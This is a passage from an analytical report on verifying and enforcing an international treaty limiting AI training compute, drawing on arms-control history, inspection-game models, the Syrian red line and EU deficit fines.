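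They find this trade-off between transparency and security in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain opposed them because they would have exposed its weakness. The most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

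Iraq after 1991 is the most instructive case for a decision rule. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Other governments could not tell which of these was the reason for the obstruction.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence if compliant states also have reasons to refuse. If 90% of violators and 5% of compliant states would turn inspectors away, the same rates as in the satellite example, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 2% to 27%. If 45% of compliant states would refuse, because they are protecting valuable models or military projects, the probability rises only to just under 4%. The treaty can still make refusal itself a violation, as Carlson's reading of the nuclear rules does, but it would then punish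 many states that were only protecting secrets.

Data centres hold many secrets, including the weights of unreleased models, training methods and customers' data. Inspectors can visit in person with surprisingly little risk to these secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, that someone walking through a data centre sees the layout, machines and cables, which are what an inspector came to see. But such a visit reveals little about the computations, and connecting instruments to learn more puts the secrets at risk again.

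Harack and colleagues hope that cryptography can resolve this trade-off. An operator would hand over a short code that commits it to the contents of a file without revealing them. Later, inside a data centre that both sides trust, a program would confirm that the operator had supplied the same file, check it against the rules and report only the result. They point out that earlier pessimists, including Vaynman and Volpe, did not examine such techniques. If the techniques work against a determined state, which nobody has yet shown, the trade-off becomes much milder for AI than it was for missiles.

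Better technology may help less than expected. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Suppose the monitoring state gets better software for analysing chip logs. It can now detect smaller violations, but it can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable the country's computing is and which sites do secret work. The monitored state also has to worry about future software, since its rival can store the logs, so it shares less. With less data, the monitoring state is less certain of compliance, and the treaty's opponents there use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the monitored state even more nervous.

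Opponents of a treaty can make cheating look easy without inventing anything. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how easily a country could do it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

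Daley proposes monitoring systems that let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government, and that it would slow the cycle without ending it. No AI agreement has gone through the cycle, so he argues from analogies. Still, his argument suggests that a decision rule can limit demands for more verification. If the treaty sets how many chip-hours may remain unverified, critics at home must persuade the parties to amend it before they can raise the standard, whereas if the treaty leaves the number open, they can cite each new doubt as a reason to ask for more.

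The trade-off also depends on politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can bring adversaries to an agreement. Some who had expected deception then take a calculated risk on intensive verification. An AI agreement might have to wait for such a moment, and its drafters would need the technology ready by then.

### A limit that loses its meaning

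A fixed limit on computation makes the legal question simple, because a training run either exceeded it or did not. But as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without exceeding the limit. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft allows outside a monitored facility would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as assumed earlier, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in under seven months. After four years, they could do it in about three weeks.

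Daley separates this problem from that of hidden data centres, which better detectors can help find. When algorithms improve, the detectors may work perfectly and correctly show that everyone is obeying the limit, but the limit no longer prevents what the parties feared, so the treaty body has no violation to declare. The same thing can happen when a developer gives a finished model more computing time to reason about each answer, which can add new capabilities without another training run.

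Somebody therefore has to keep changing the limit, and the rule for changing it may matter as much as the rule for punishing violations. Under a consensus rule, a government whose laboratories have just found a way to do more with less computation can block the change. Older treaties could change slowly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely fit, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the IAEA did not agree on a model for wider inspection powers until 1997. If efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall more than 700-fold in six years.

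Lowering the limit is safer, but it also makes the treaty harder to verify. It brings universities, small companies and older chips under the treaty, so inspectors have more sites to watch and each violation leaves fewer traces. The parties therefore can't keep the limit both safe and easy to verify for long.

### Why a finished model is hard to take back

Inspectors can destroy chemical weapons, and a state can ship its enriched uranium abroad, as Iran did when it sent most of its stock to Russia after the 2015 nuclear deal. A trained model is a file, so a government can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that no copy of a piece of data exists.

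What Iklé calls restorative measures fail here because the body can order a violator to give up the model but can't tell whether it has obeyed. The body can still punish the violator, but only after the violator has what it wanted. A regime supplies "information, not a warning", in Daley's words, if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

The loss isn't always total, because a copied model still needs chips to run on, and running millions of copies at once takes a great many. Other states could limit the violator's advantage by cutting off its supply of chips or insisting on control of data centres. That helps less if the violator already has the chips, or if other groups obtain the model file and run it themselves. Deletion can also fail even if the government acts in good faith, for example because an employee or a foreign spy took a copy before the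 government stepped in.

The threshold of proof depends on the harm of waiting, which rises abruptly when a training run ends. If a decision is delayed by a week at that point, the parties may go from disputing chip logs to disputing a finished model that nobody can recall. A standard of proof that ignores how close the run is to completion will be too strict near the end or too loose at the beginning.

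### Evidence in private hands

Companies, rather than the governments that sign treaties, run most of the world's frontier AI laboratories and data centres. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that these laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules for them. Chemical arms control is a partial precedent. The OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants, and every member must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its own criminal law.

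When a private company breaks the limit, the enforcement body has to decide whether the company's government is also responsible. The company might have acted without the government's knowledge or with its quiet approval, and the missing chip-hours look the same in both cases. A sensible rule would give the government a short time to stop the company and hand over the records. The government would be treated as having enforced the treaty if it did so, and as responsible for the violation if it stalled. However, the body may not have time to wait.

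Company employees may also reveal violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use hardware, and the other three are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The human checks need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many accomplices a violation requires and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about these checks when the stakes are high, because a government can give sensitive work to people it trusts and keep them away from interviewers.

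Verifying AI development would require inspectors who can judge whether a log conceals a training run, a skill for which AI companies pay highly. During the INF Treaty's 13 years of inspections, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks leaving it, which required patience and a measuring device. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put IAEA and OPCW inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier laboratories at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. At $500,000 each, a hundred AI inspectors, about as many inspectors as the OPCW has, would cost $50 million a year, roughly half the OPCW's budget.

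Cheaper ways of staffing the body can weaken its findings. If it borrows experts from industry, the accused state can object that they work for its competitors. If it hires young specialists for a few years, they may hope for a job at a company they inspect. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise.

### Where the comparison holds

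Despite these differences, large AI projects, like missile silos and enrichment plants, are hard to build unnoticed. The biggest data centres are industrial sites with substations and cooling equipment. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

Advanced chips also come from very few places. Harack and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture. By contrast, someone can write a cyberweapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary computers. The narrow supply chain also makes cutting off a violator's supply of new chips a more credible response, because a handful of governments can do it without waiting for a vote, though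 the violator would still have the chips it already owns.

Both advantages are smaller when the violation is smaller. A thousand H100s need about 1.4 megawatts, which a factory might use, and they can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Chips are also hard to track. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. If a register located 99.9% of them, 3,760 would still be missing. If those were all H100s held by one violator, they could complete the same run in about eight days.

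For this reason, whether AI development can be verified depends on its scale. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4×10^24 FLOP, four times the MIRI draft's limit. A reader could therefore accept everything in their working paper and still doubt that inspectors could enforce the MIRI limit.

What the agreement is supposed to do matters too. Harack and colleagues rated several kinds, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can split training among many sites with little loss and that algorithms improve quickly:

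| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources in a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
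| Regulating AI weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

They conclude that agreements of the first three kinds are roughly as verifiable as their historical counterparts, such as deals to supply civilian nuclear technology. The political limit is also the same, since the supplier must be able to accept the risk of misuse. Pooling is easier to verify because partners in a joint institution see what happens to their contributions, as the members of the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s.

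A ban on large training runs belongs to the fifth kind, so the comparison with past treaties does not yet cover it. The "yes" in the last column assumes several years of work on hardware and procedures, and governments willing to install the results. Baker and colleagues similarly think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that violators will probably be able to evade the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. The two groups share an author, Miles Brundage, and draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be.

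### Racing the clock

A response can prevent a violation from succeeding only if it comes in time. The parties have to detect the violation, decide what it is and act, and together these steps must take less than the breakout time:

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time.

The times below assume that each H100 runs at 40% of its rated speed, a little less than the 50% assumed earlier. The rated speed is about 990 TFLOP (trillion operations) a second, so each chip contributes about 4×10^14 FLOP a second.

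| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

These are the times a violator needs to reach a legal limit, or a hundred times that limit, rather than to build a dangerous system. If such a system takes 10^26 FLOP, the other parties have most of a year to respond to a violator with 10,000 chips. The figures also assume that the chips are already installed. A state that must first secretly buy chips and build a facility for them gives its rivals months of extra warning, which is a good reason to monitor purchases as well as computations.

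Existing procedures are too slow for the shorter training runs. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take eight and a half days from notice to completion. In that time, 10,000 chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP run nearly three times. The IAEA's Board took 27 months to find Iran in non-compliance in 2005, while 100 chips could finish a run of that size in less than ten months.

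The IAEA has set itself detection times according to how quickly a state could turn each material into parts for a bomb:

| Material | IAEA's goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|
| Unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | One year |

Even the strictest goal is a compromise, since the IAEA estimates that a state could convert plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. The goals also cover only detection, not the time the Board and the Security Council need to act afterwards.

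The 2015 Iran deal allowed for decision time much better. Before it, Iran could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The negotiators chose limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks that would extend this to at least a year. Iran could dispute access to a suspicious site for no more than 24 days. A complaint about non-performance could take about 65 days to go through every stage, including the 30 days before sanctions returned. If one procedure followed the other, they would take about 89 days in total, leaving about nine months of the year for detection and for the other states' response.

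That margin depended on the physical limits. In February 2023, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had expanded its enrichment, a senior Pentagon official estimated the breakout time at about 12 days. By then, the 24-day access procedure would have taken about twice as long as the violation it was meant to expose.

Limiting how many chips any party can use without supervision is the AI counterpart of limiting centrifuges. Suppose the parties expect to lose track of no more than 1,000 chips, and need four days to decide and seven to respond. Those chips can reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so checks must be at most 18 days apart. With 10,000 chips, reaching the limit would take less time than the four days needed to decide, so the parties would need continuous monitoring and a faster decision. If 20% of a million declared chips remained outside the monitoring system,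 they could pass the limit in three and a half hours.

A short breakout time weakens deterrence as well as prevention. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that considers arming in secret compares what it stands to win before the next check with what it loses if the agreement collapses. Let *s* be the chance that the project succeeds before the next check, and *d* the chance that the other side notices an unfinished project. Let *B* be the benefit of keeping the agreement, *W* the prize for success and *k* the cost of trying. If the others monitor by intelligence alone, and leaving out a small correction for delay, the state complies when

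[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)]*B* ≥ *sW* − *k*.

The first *s* is there because a successful project becomes known and ends the agreement too. With a benefit of 10, a prize of 30 and a cost of 0.5, the detection needed is as follows:

| Chance of success before the next check (*s*) | Chance of detection needed (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 79% |
| Above 35% | No detection rate is enough |

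Coe and Vaynman assume that a project makes only modest progress between checks, because the other side can react quickly. That was reasonable for battleships, but an AI violator with 10,000 unmonitored chips and a month between checks would almost certainly finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, so the quality of the sensors would hardly matter.

Secrecy can delay verification. Harack and colleagues explain that an operator may prefer to lock its records away and let the other side examine them later, when they are less sensitive. But the verifier wants to see them immediately. A six-month delay might make monitoring acceptable to an army but useless against a training run that takes a week.

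### Stopping a run before the dispute is settled

No international body is likely to settle a contested accusation in three days, but one could order a halt to the chips' use while it investigates. Lawyers call such an order a provisional measure. It keeps the situation from getting worse without deciding who is right.

International courts can already order provisional measures before they hear a full case. The International Court of Justice does so under Article 41 of its Statute, and it mainly asks whether the claim is plausible and whether waiting could cause irreparable harm. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Japan to stop an experimental tuna fishing programme that Australia and New Zealand opposed. A year later, arbitrators found that they had no authority over the dispute and lifted the order. While it was in force, Japan lost some fishing and the tuna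 were not at risk.

Training runs are fairly well suited to a temporary pause. Developers regularly save a run's state so that they can resume after a breakdown, and they can resume after a false alarm in the same way. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 10,000 costs about $310 million. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for two weeks wastes about $3 million. A company may lose more if a competitor gets ahead, but the harm is small compared with that of sanctions, and most of it ends when the pause does.

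The threshold formula therefore gives a low standard of proof, perhaps as low as the 10% required for a short-notice inspection in the earlier example. A single satellite alarm, which put the probability of a violation at 27%, would then be enough to justify a pause. The body could decide about sanctions once it knew more.

Compliance with such an order is also easier to verify than compliance with the limit itself. The parties may argue over logs for weeks about whether a run exceeded the limit, but they can see on an electricity meter within the hour whether 10,000 chips have stopped. A government that refuses the order commits a new and much more obvious violation, and the other parties can respond without first agreeing about the original one. Daley likewise wants checks during training, a rapid challenge procedure and graduated consequences that start with closer inspection and may extend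 to suspended market access.

Low standards of proof produce many mistakes. At 27%, nearly three pauses in four would stop an innocent operator, and a government could make accusations simply to slow a rival's laboratories. The treaty could make pauses short, limit how many each member may request and charge the cost of abusive requests to the accuser, as the test-ban treaty can for inspections. It would also have to specify what happens when a pause's time limit ends. If the pause lapses unless the body renews it, a deadlock lets the run continue. A pause that lasts until the body lifts it could leave the chips idle during a deadlock, perhaps for years, and states may refuse to sign.

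Hardware could carry out the pause automatically. Harack and colleagues mention chips that work only with a valid licence, so that a verifier can check a run before it begins. Baker and colleagues worry that whoever controls such a mechanism could abuse it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. In an agreement run by two powers, that safeguard would let a party accused of a violation veto its own pause. The parties could avoid this by requiring both signatures to renew a licence but only one to withdraw it, but then either could shut down the other's data centres at will.

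Provisional measures also depend on states obeying them. In June 1973 the International Court of Justice told France to avoid nuclear tests that would drop radioactive fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France denied that the court had any authority in the matter and kept testing in the atmosphere that summer and the next. An order to stop is also of little use against a site nobody has found. It would work best at declared data centres, where the other parties know where the chips are and can see whether they are running.

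## Do rules fixed in advance make enforcement more credible?

A treaty can specify in advance how the parties will respond to a violation, or it can leave the response to whoever is in charge when the violation is discovered. Deciding in advance saves time, which is crucial if a training run can finish in days. It may also deter better, because a violator has fewer people to persuade when the response is already set. But governments sometimes decline to apply their own rules, and a rule that suits today's technology may be useless in three years.

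### What an inspector gains by announcing a plan

The formal argument for fixed rules comes from inspection games, mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may want to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces these models to disarmament studies of the 1960s and shows that an inspector can often act as a "leader", who announces a strategy and is bound by it.

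Suppose a state gains 4 from a violation that the inspector misses and loses 6 from one that the inspector catches. The inspector loses 1 for each inspection and 10 for each missed violation. An inspection always reveals a violation in time to stop it.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | State 0, inspector −1 | State −6, inspector −1 |
| **Inspector stays away** | State 0, inspector 0 | State +4, inspector −10 |

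Without a binding plan, neither side can settle on one course of action. If the inspector always came, the state would comply, and the inspector would then save money by staying away. If the inspector never came, the state would violate. Both therefore have to act unpredictably, and each chooses its odds of inspecting or violating so that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

The state violates 10% of the time, which leaves the inspector indifferent between losing 1 on a visit and risking a loss of 10 by staying away. The inspector visits 40% of the time, which leaves the state indifferent between violating and complying, because 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 0 when the inspection rate *p* is 0.4. On average, the inspector loses 0.4 from visits and 0.6 from missed violations (0.6 × 0.1 × 10), for a total of 1.

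If the inspector now publicly commits to a rate of 41%, a violation would give the state an average payoff of −0.1, so the state complies and the inspector loses only 0.41. The inspector visits almost exactly as often as before, but it avoids the losses from missed violations because the state no longer has any reason to risk one.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for a class of two-by-two games, building on Michael Maschler's 1966 work. The best announced rate is the one the inspector would have used anyway, or slightly above it. The state's average result is the same with or without the announcement (zero in this example). A government therefore loses nothing by accepting such a plan, at least in the model.

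### When nobody believes the announcement

Once the state complies, every visit finds nothing and lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, so the inspector would like to skip the next one. If the state expects this, the announcement has no effect and both sides are back in the first game. Von Stengel notes that, for this reason, the result requires an inspector with the power to commit to inspecting a state that complies.

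If the state thinks the inspector may break its word and not inspect at all, the inspector can make up for some doubt by announcing and carrying out more visits.

| How likely the state thinks it is that the inspector will keep its word | Rate the inspector has to announce | Inspector's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Below 40% | No rate is high enough | No gain from announcing |

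At 40%, the inspector has to visit every time and saves nothing compared with having no plan. A body with a poor record therefore has to visit more often to achieve the same deterrence, and a body with a very poor record can't achieve it at all.

Economists know this difficulty from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It may say it will never pay for dams there, but once the houses are built, paying for dams makes sense. People foresee this, so they build anyway. Similarly, a treaty member may sincerely threaten sanctions but find, after a violation, that imposing them would only add to the damage.

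One remedy is to let a random device make the inspector's choice. Von Stengel suggests a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can check. Under an AI treaty, a computer that both sides had examined could draw data centres from a register each month, and every member could see whether inspectors visited those drawn. This works well for inspections, which are cheap and frequent. No similar device exists for sanctions, because a government has to impose them on its own traders each time.

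Whether a plan deters violations also depends on whether the state can tell when the inspections are over. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of visits to use over a longer period, and the state can count them. The state complies while visits remain and violates once they run out. With two months, one visit, only one worthwhile violation and the same gains and losses for the state, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with a probability of 29%. If that visit happens, the state can violate in the second month without risk.

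Under an annual quota of inspections, such as the three or seven that the test-ban negotiators argued about, a state can know towards the end of the year that it has seen the last visit. Von Stengel mentions an alternative in which the treaty fixes the average frequency of inspections and a public lottery sets the dates. The state can then never be sure that no more visits are coming, but the inspectors' budget is harder to plan.

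### When an enforcer does better by waiting

An enforcer can sometimes do better by letting the offender move first and then reacting, if it can, than by committing in advance. In a general analysis, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, find that a leader, the side that commits first, does at least as well as it would if both sides chose at the same time. That finding compares committing with choosing simultaneously, not with moving second.

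*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares enforcers who set their effort in advance with those who wait until they see the offence. It considers offences that vary in size and that everyone can see, such as an oil spill or a theft. An enforcer who waits can investigate large offences thoroughly and small ones lightly. A thief who knows this steals less, to avoid attracting attention. An enforcer who has promised the same effort for every case deters theft more directly but wastes money on small cases.

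Waiting until after a theft to decide how much to investigate is better than committing in advance if the penalty is low. Announcing more investigations then barely changes the thief's expected penalty, but the thief still holds back in order to keep what was stolen. Committing is better if extra investigation takes few resources, because an enforcer who waits would then react strongly to big thefts and hardly at all to small ones, and a thief could avoid investigation by stealing slightly less.

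International bodies usually have weak penalties, which seems to favour waiting, but two assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI treaties. Leshem and Tabbach compare waiting only with a rigid promise that ignores the size of the offence, whereas a treaty can easily set different responses to different violations. They also assume that catching the offender repairs part of the harm. This is true of hidden chips, which a state can hand over, but hardly of a finished model, which it can copy. The case for waiting is therefore fairly good while a violator is still buying equipment but poor once training has begun.

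### How fixed rules go wrong

With a precise limit, every party knows how much it can do without triggering enforcement. Some governments will do exactly that much, and perhaps slightly more to test the response. A vague standard might keep cautious states further from the danger, but it also makes it easier for bolder states to dispute whether they have broken it. If the parties set a precise limit well below the point where harm begins, they can let everyone go right up to it.

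Small violations are harder to deal with. Suppose that each one does the enforcer 1 unit of harm and that punishing it would do the enforcer 2. Punishing any single violation is not worthwhile, so the enforcer sensibly lets each one pass, and after ten it has suffered 10 units of harm. Discretion works badly here, and so does a fixed rule applied to each violation separately. A rule that adds up a state's violations over a year and requires a response at the third would stop the losses at 3 units.

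Rules fixed in advance also become outdated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly continued development while the leader stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months, so after two years the rival would need only 5.7 months.

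As the time left to respond shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter a violation increases, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the outset. These dates depend on invented national payoffs and a scenario of very fast AI progress, so they are not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The finding that the required monitoring increases over time is more robust, provided that the parties keep adding chips.

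The same problem arises in the small inspection game. If the gain from a missed violation rises from 4 to 9, the inspector has to visit 60% of the time, and an announced rate of 40% no longer deters anyone. An annual review of the rate would help only if the parties could agree on a new one. The treaty could instead include a schedule of rising inspection rates that takes effect unless members vote to stop it. This default would favour members who want the rules to keep up with AI progress, but it would lead to some unnecessary inspections if progress slows.

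An automatic penalty can also fall on an innocent state. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms and still finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announced procedures lead the inspected party to comply. In the example, if 5% of visits to a compliant state ended in a mistaken finding and the full penalty of 6, the required inspection rate would rise only from 40% to 41%. But with one decision a month, an innocent state would be penalized about once every four years. In a treaty with 100 compliant members, there would be about two mistaken penalties a month, and most of those members would leave.

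For this reason, few people who favour fixed rules want them for severe penalties. The usual compromise is to make the first steps automatic and decide on later ones case by case. The effect of this compromise on deterrence is easy to work out if a violator that is caught always forfeits its gain.

| What follows when the inspector catches a violation | Average loss for the violator | Inspection rate needed |
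|---|---|---|
| The full penalty of 6, always | 6 | 40% |
| The full penalty, but members agree on it only half the time | 3 | 57% |
| An automatic penalty of 2, and the remaining 4 half the time | 4 | 50% |
| An automatic penalty of 2 and nothing more | 2 | 67% |

Complete discretion leaves the inspector 17 percentage points worse off in this example, and a modest automatic step recovers 7 of them. This step might be closer inspection or a stop to deliveries of new chips. The body can reverse either within days if it has made a mistake, but the step would still have to be unpleasant enough to matter.

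### The American red line in Syria

In August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, reporters asked President Barack Obama what might lead him to use military force. He said a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not specify the quantity of weapons, the standard of evidence, the response or a deadline.

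The Syrian government seems to have explored this gap. Reports of small chemical attacks multiplied in the spring of 2013. In June the White House said it was highly confident that Syrian forces had used sarin, and estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. In response, it promised the rebels more support. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other estimates were considerably lower.

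Obama prepared a strike. On 29 August the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he would ask Congress first. A Senate committee voted ten to seven to approve the strike, but neither the full Senate nor the House voted on it, and many members were opposed. John Kerry, the Secretary of State, tried to reassure the public that the strike would be "unbelievably small". A violator could reasonably conclude that both the chance of punishment and the punishment itself were modest.

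Then Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, an idea Kerry had raised in an offhand remark. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan on 14 September. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by mid-2014 it had surrendered the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

People who favour discretion and people who favour rules both cite this episode. Obama's defenders argue that a few days of bombing would have destroyed far less than 1,300 tonnes, and they are probably right, since aircraft can't safely bomb nerve agents. The threat did not prevent the Ghouta attack, but in September it still seemed serious enough to make Syria and Russia offer concessions to avoid a strike.

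The bargain did not remove whatever chemical weapons Syria had hidden, and it did not stop chemical attacks. From 2014 Syrian forces dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical that states may own but may not use as a weapon. The United States did not strike in response. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. President Donald Trump had announced no rule for responding to such attacks, but he fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days. The next big attack, at Douma, came a year later. Neither the earlier announced threat nor Trump's strike deterred the next attack, but the comparison is weak evidence about announcing rules in advance because the two presidents also had different views.

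Critics also claim that Obama's retreat weakened American threats elsewhere, and some link it to Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014. Daryl Press, a political scientist, argues against this kind of link in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He studied crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept earlier promises. But Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, using data on many disputes, concluded in 2015 that states that back down do face more challenges afterwards. Crimea mattered so much to Russia that Obama's retreat over Syria is unlikely to have decided whether Russia seized it. Backing down may hurt a treaty body's credibility more than a great power's, because a treaty body has no army or economy of its own and others must judge it mostly by its record.

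The red line is a rather weak test of fixed rules, because it was hardly a rule. Obama had publicly committed only to taking an attack seriously. An equivalent of von Stengel's roulette wheel would have been a vote in Congress beforehand, authorising a particular strike if inspectors confirmed an attack above a certain size. Congress might well have refused, and its refusal would have shown in 2012 that the threat was empty, before anyone relied on it.

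### Fines of zero in the European Union

Unlike the red line, the European Union's deficit rules set a numerical limit, 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) for a government's annual budget deficit, and came with a procedure, deadlines and fines. In November 2003, when France and Germany were both above the limit, the finance ministers of the member states declined to take the next step against them. Several of the ministers could expect their own governments to exceed the limit one day, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

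After the euro debt crisis, the member states tried to make the fines almost automatic. Under rules adopted in 2011, the European Commission, the EU's executive, would propose fining a euro country 0.2% of GDP if it took no effective action to reduce an excessive deficit. The fine would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. As with the snapback of sanctions on Iran, the penalty applies unless a vote stops it, though the veto is weaker here.

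The first test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. The 2015 deficits were about 5% of GDP in Spain and 4.4% in Portugal, and the fines could have been around €2 billion and €360 million respectively. But the rules allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine because of exceptional economic circumstances, or after a reasoned request from the country. Both countries sent a request. The Commission proposed fines of zero on 27 July, and these took effect in August.

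The reversed vote worked as its designers had intended, but it made no difference because taking the decision away from the ministers moved the political pressure to the Commission, which had to name the amount. The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had already shown how it handled that pressure when he was asked in May why France had received extra leeway over its deficit and answered "because it is France".

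There were decent reasons for leniency. Both countries had been through a severe recession and painful reforms, and a fine would have increased the deficits it was meant to punish. The British had just voted to leave the EU, and a fine would have helped the EU's opponents elsewhere. Portugal had also changed its government in late 2015, so a fine would have punished the new government for its predecessor's budget. A bank rescue that December accounted for about 1.4 percentage points of Portugal's deficit.

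The EU gave both countries new deadlines, and Portugal brought its deficit below 3% in 2016 and Spain in 2018. Economic growth accounted for much of the reduction. Supporters of discretion can argue that the Commission got the deficits down without harming either country. Those who favor rules can reply that other governments learned that the threat of a 0.2% fine was not credible, and that by 2024 the EU had still never fined a member for an excessive deficit.

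The EU had, however, fined Spain almost €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. That fine was small, the facts were clear, and no finance minister had to defend falsifying accounts. In 2024 the EU made its deficit fines smaller too. A country now pays at most 0.05% of GDP for each six-month period until it acts. A smaller fine deters less than a large one if countries are equally sure that either would be imposed, but it deters more than a large fine that nobody expects.

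### Triggers that miss what they are meant to catch

Even a rule that everyone is willing to apply has no effect if it isn't triggered. A team led by Francesca Gomez tested this for AI incidents, such as a cyberattack carried out with a model or the theft of a model's weights. Gomez and Machado summarize the work in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* The team drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents governments should handle together, based partly on rules in public health, finance and aviation. It then applied them to ten cases and compared the criteria with the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI models.

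Gomez and Machado describe three patterns in existing rules that are likely to cause under-detection when developers do the reporting. The last column of the table applies each pattern to a treaty on AI development.

| Pattern | Example | What it would mean under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger requires confirmed harm | SB 53 covers stolen model weights only if death, injury or property damage follows | Members could respond only after a forbidden training run had finished |
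| The rule looks at incidents one at a time | SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up | Many small gaps in chip logs would pass, though together they might hide a banned run |
| Nobody can test the threshold in time | The AI Act refers to infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights | Members would argue over whether a model was "dangerous" while its owner copied it |

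The only company that could report a harm often cannot see it. A developer may notice that somebody has stolen a model, but it cannot see what the thief does with it on other people's computers. The team therefore wants some events to trigger a response at once, as a single case of smallpox does under the World Health Organization's rules. These events include the theft of model weights, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss of control over a model.

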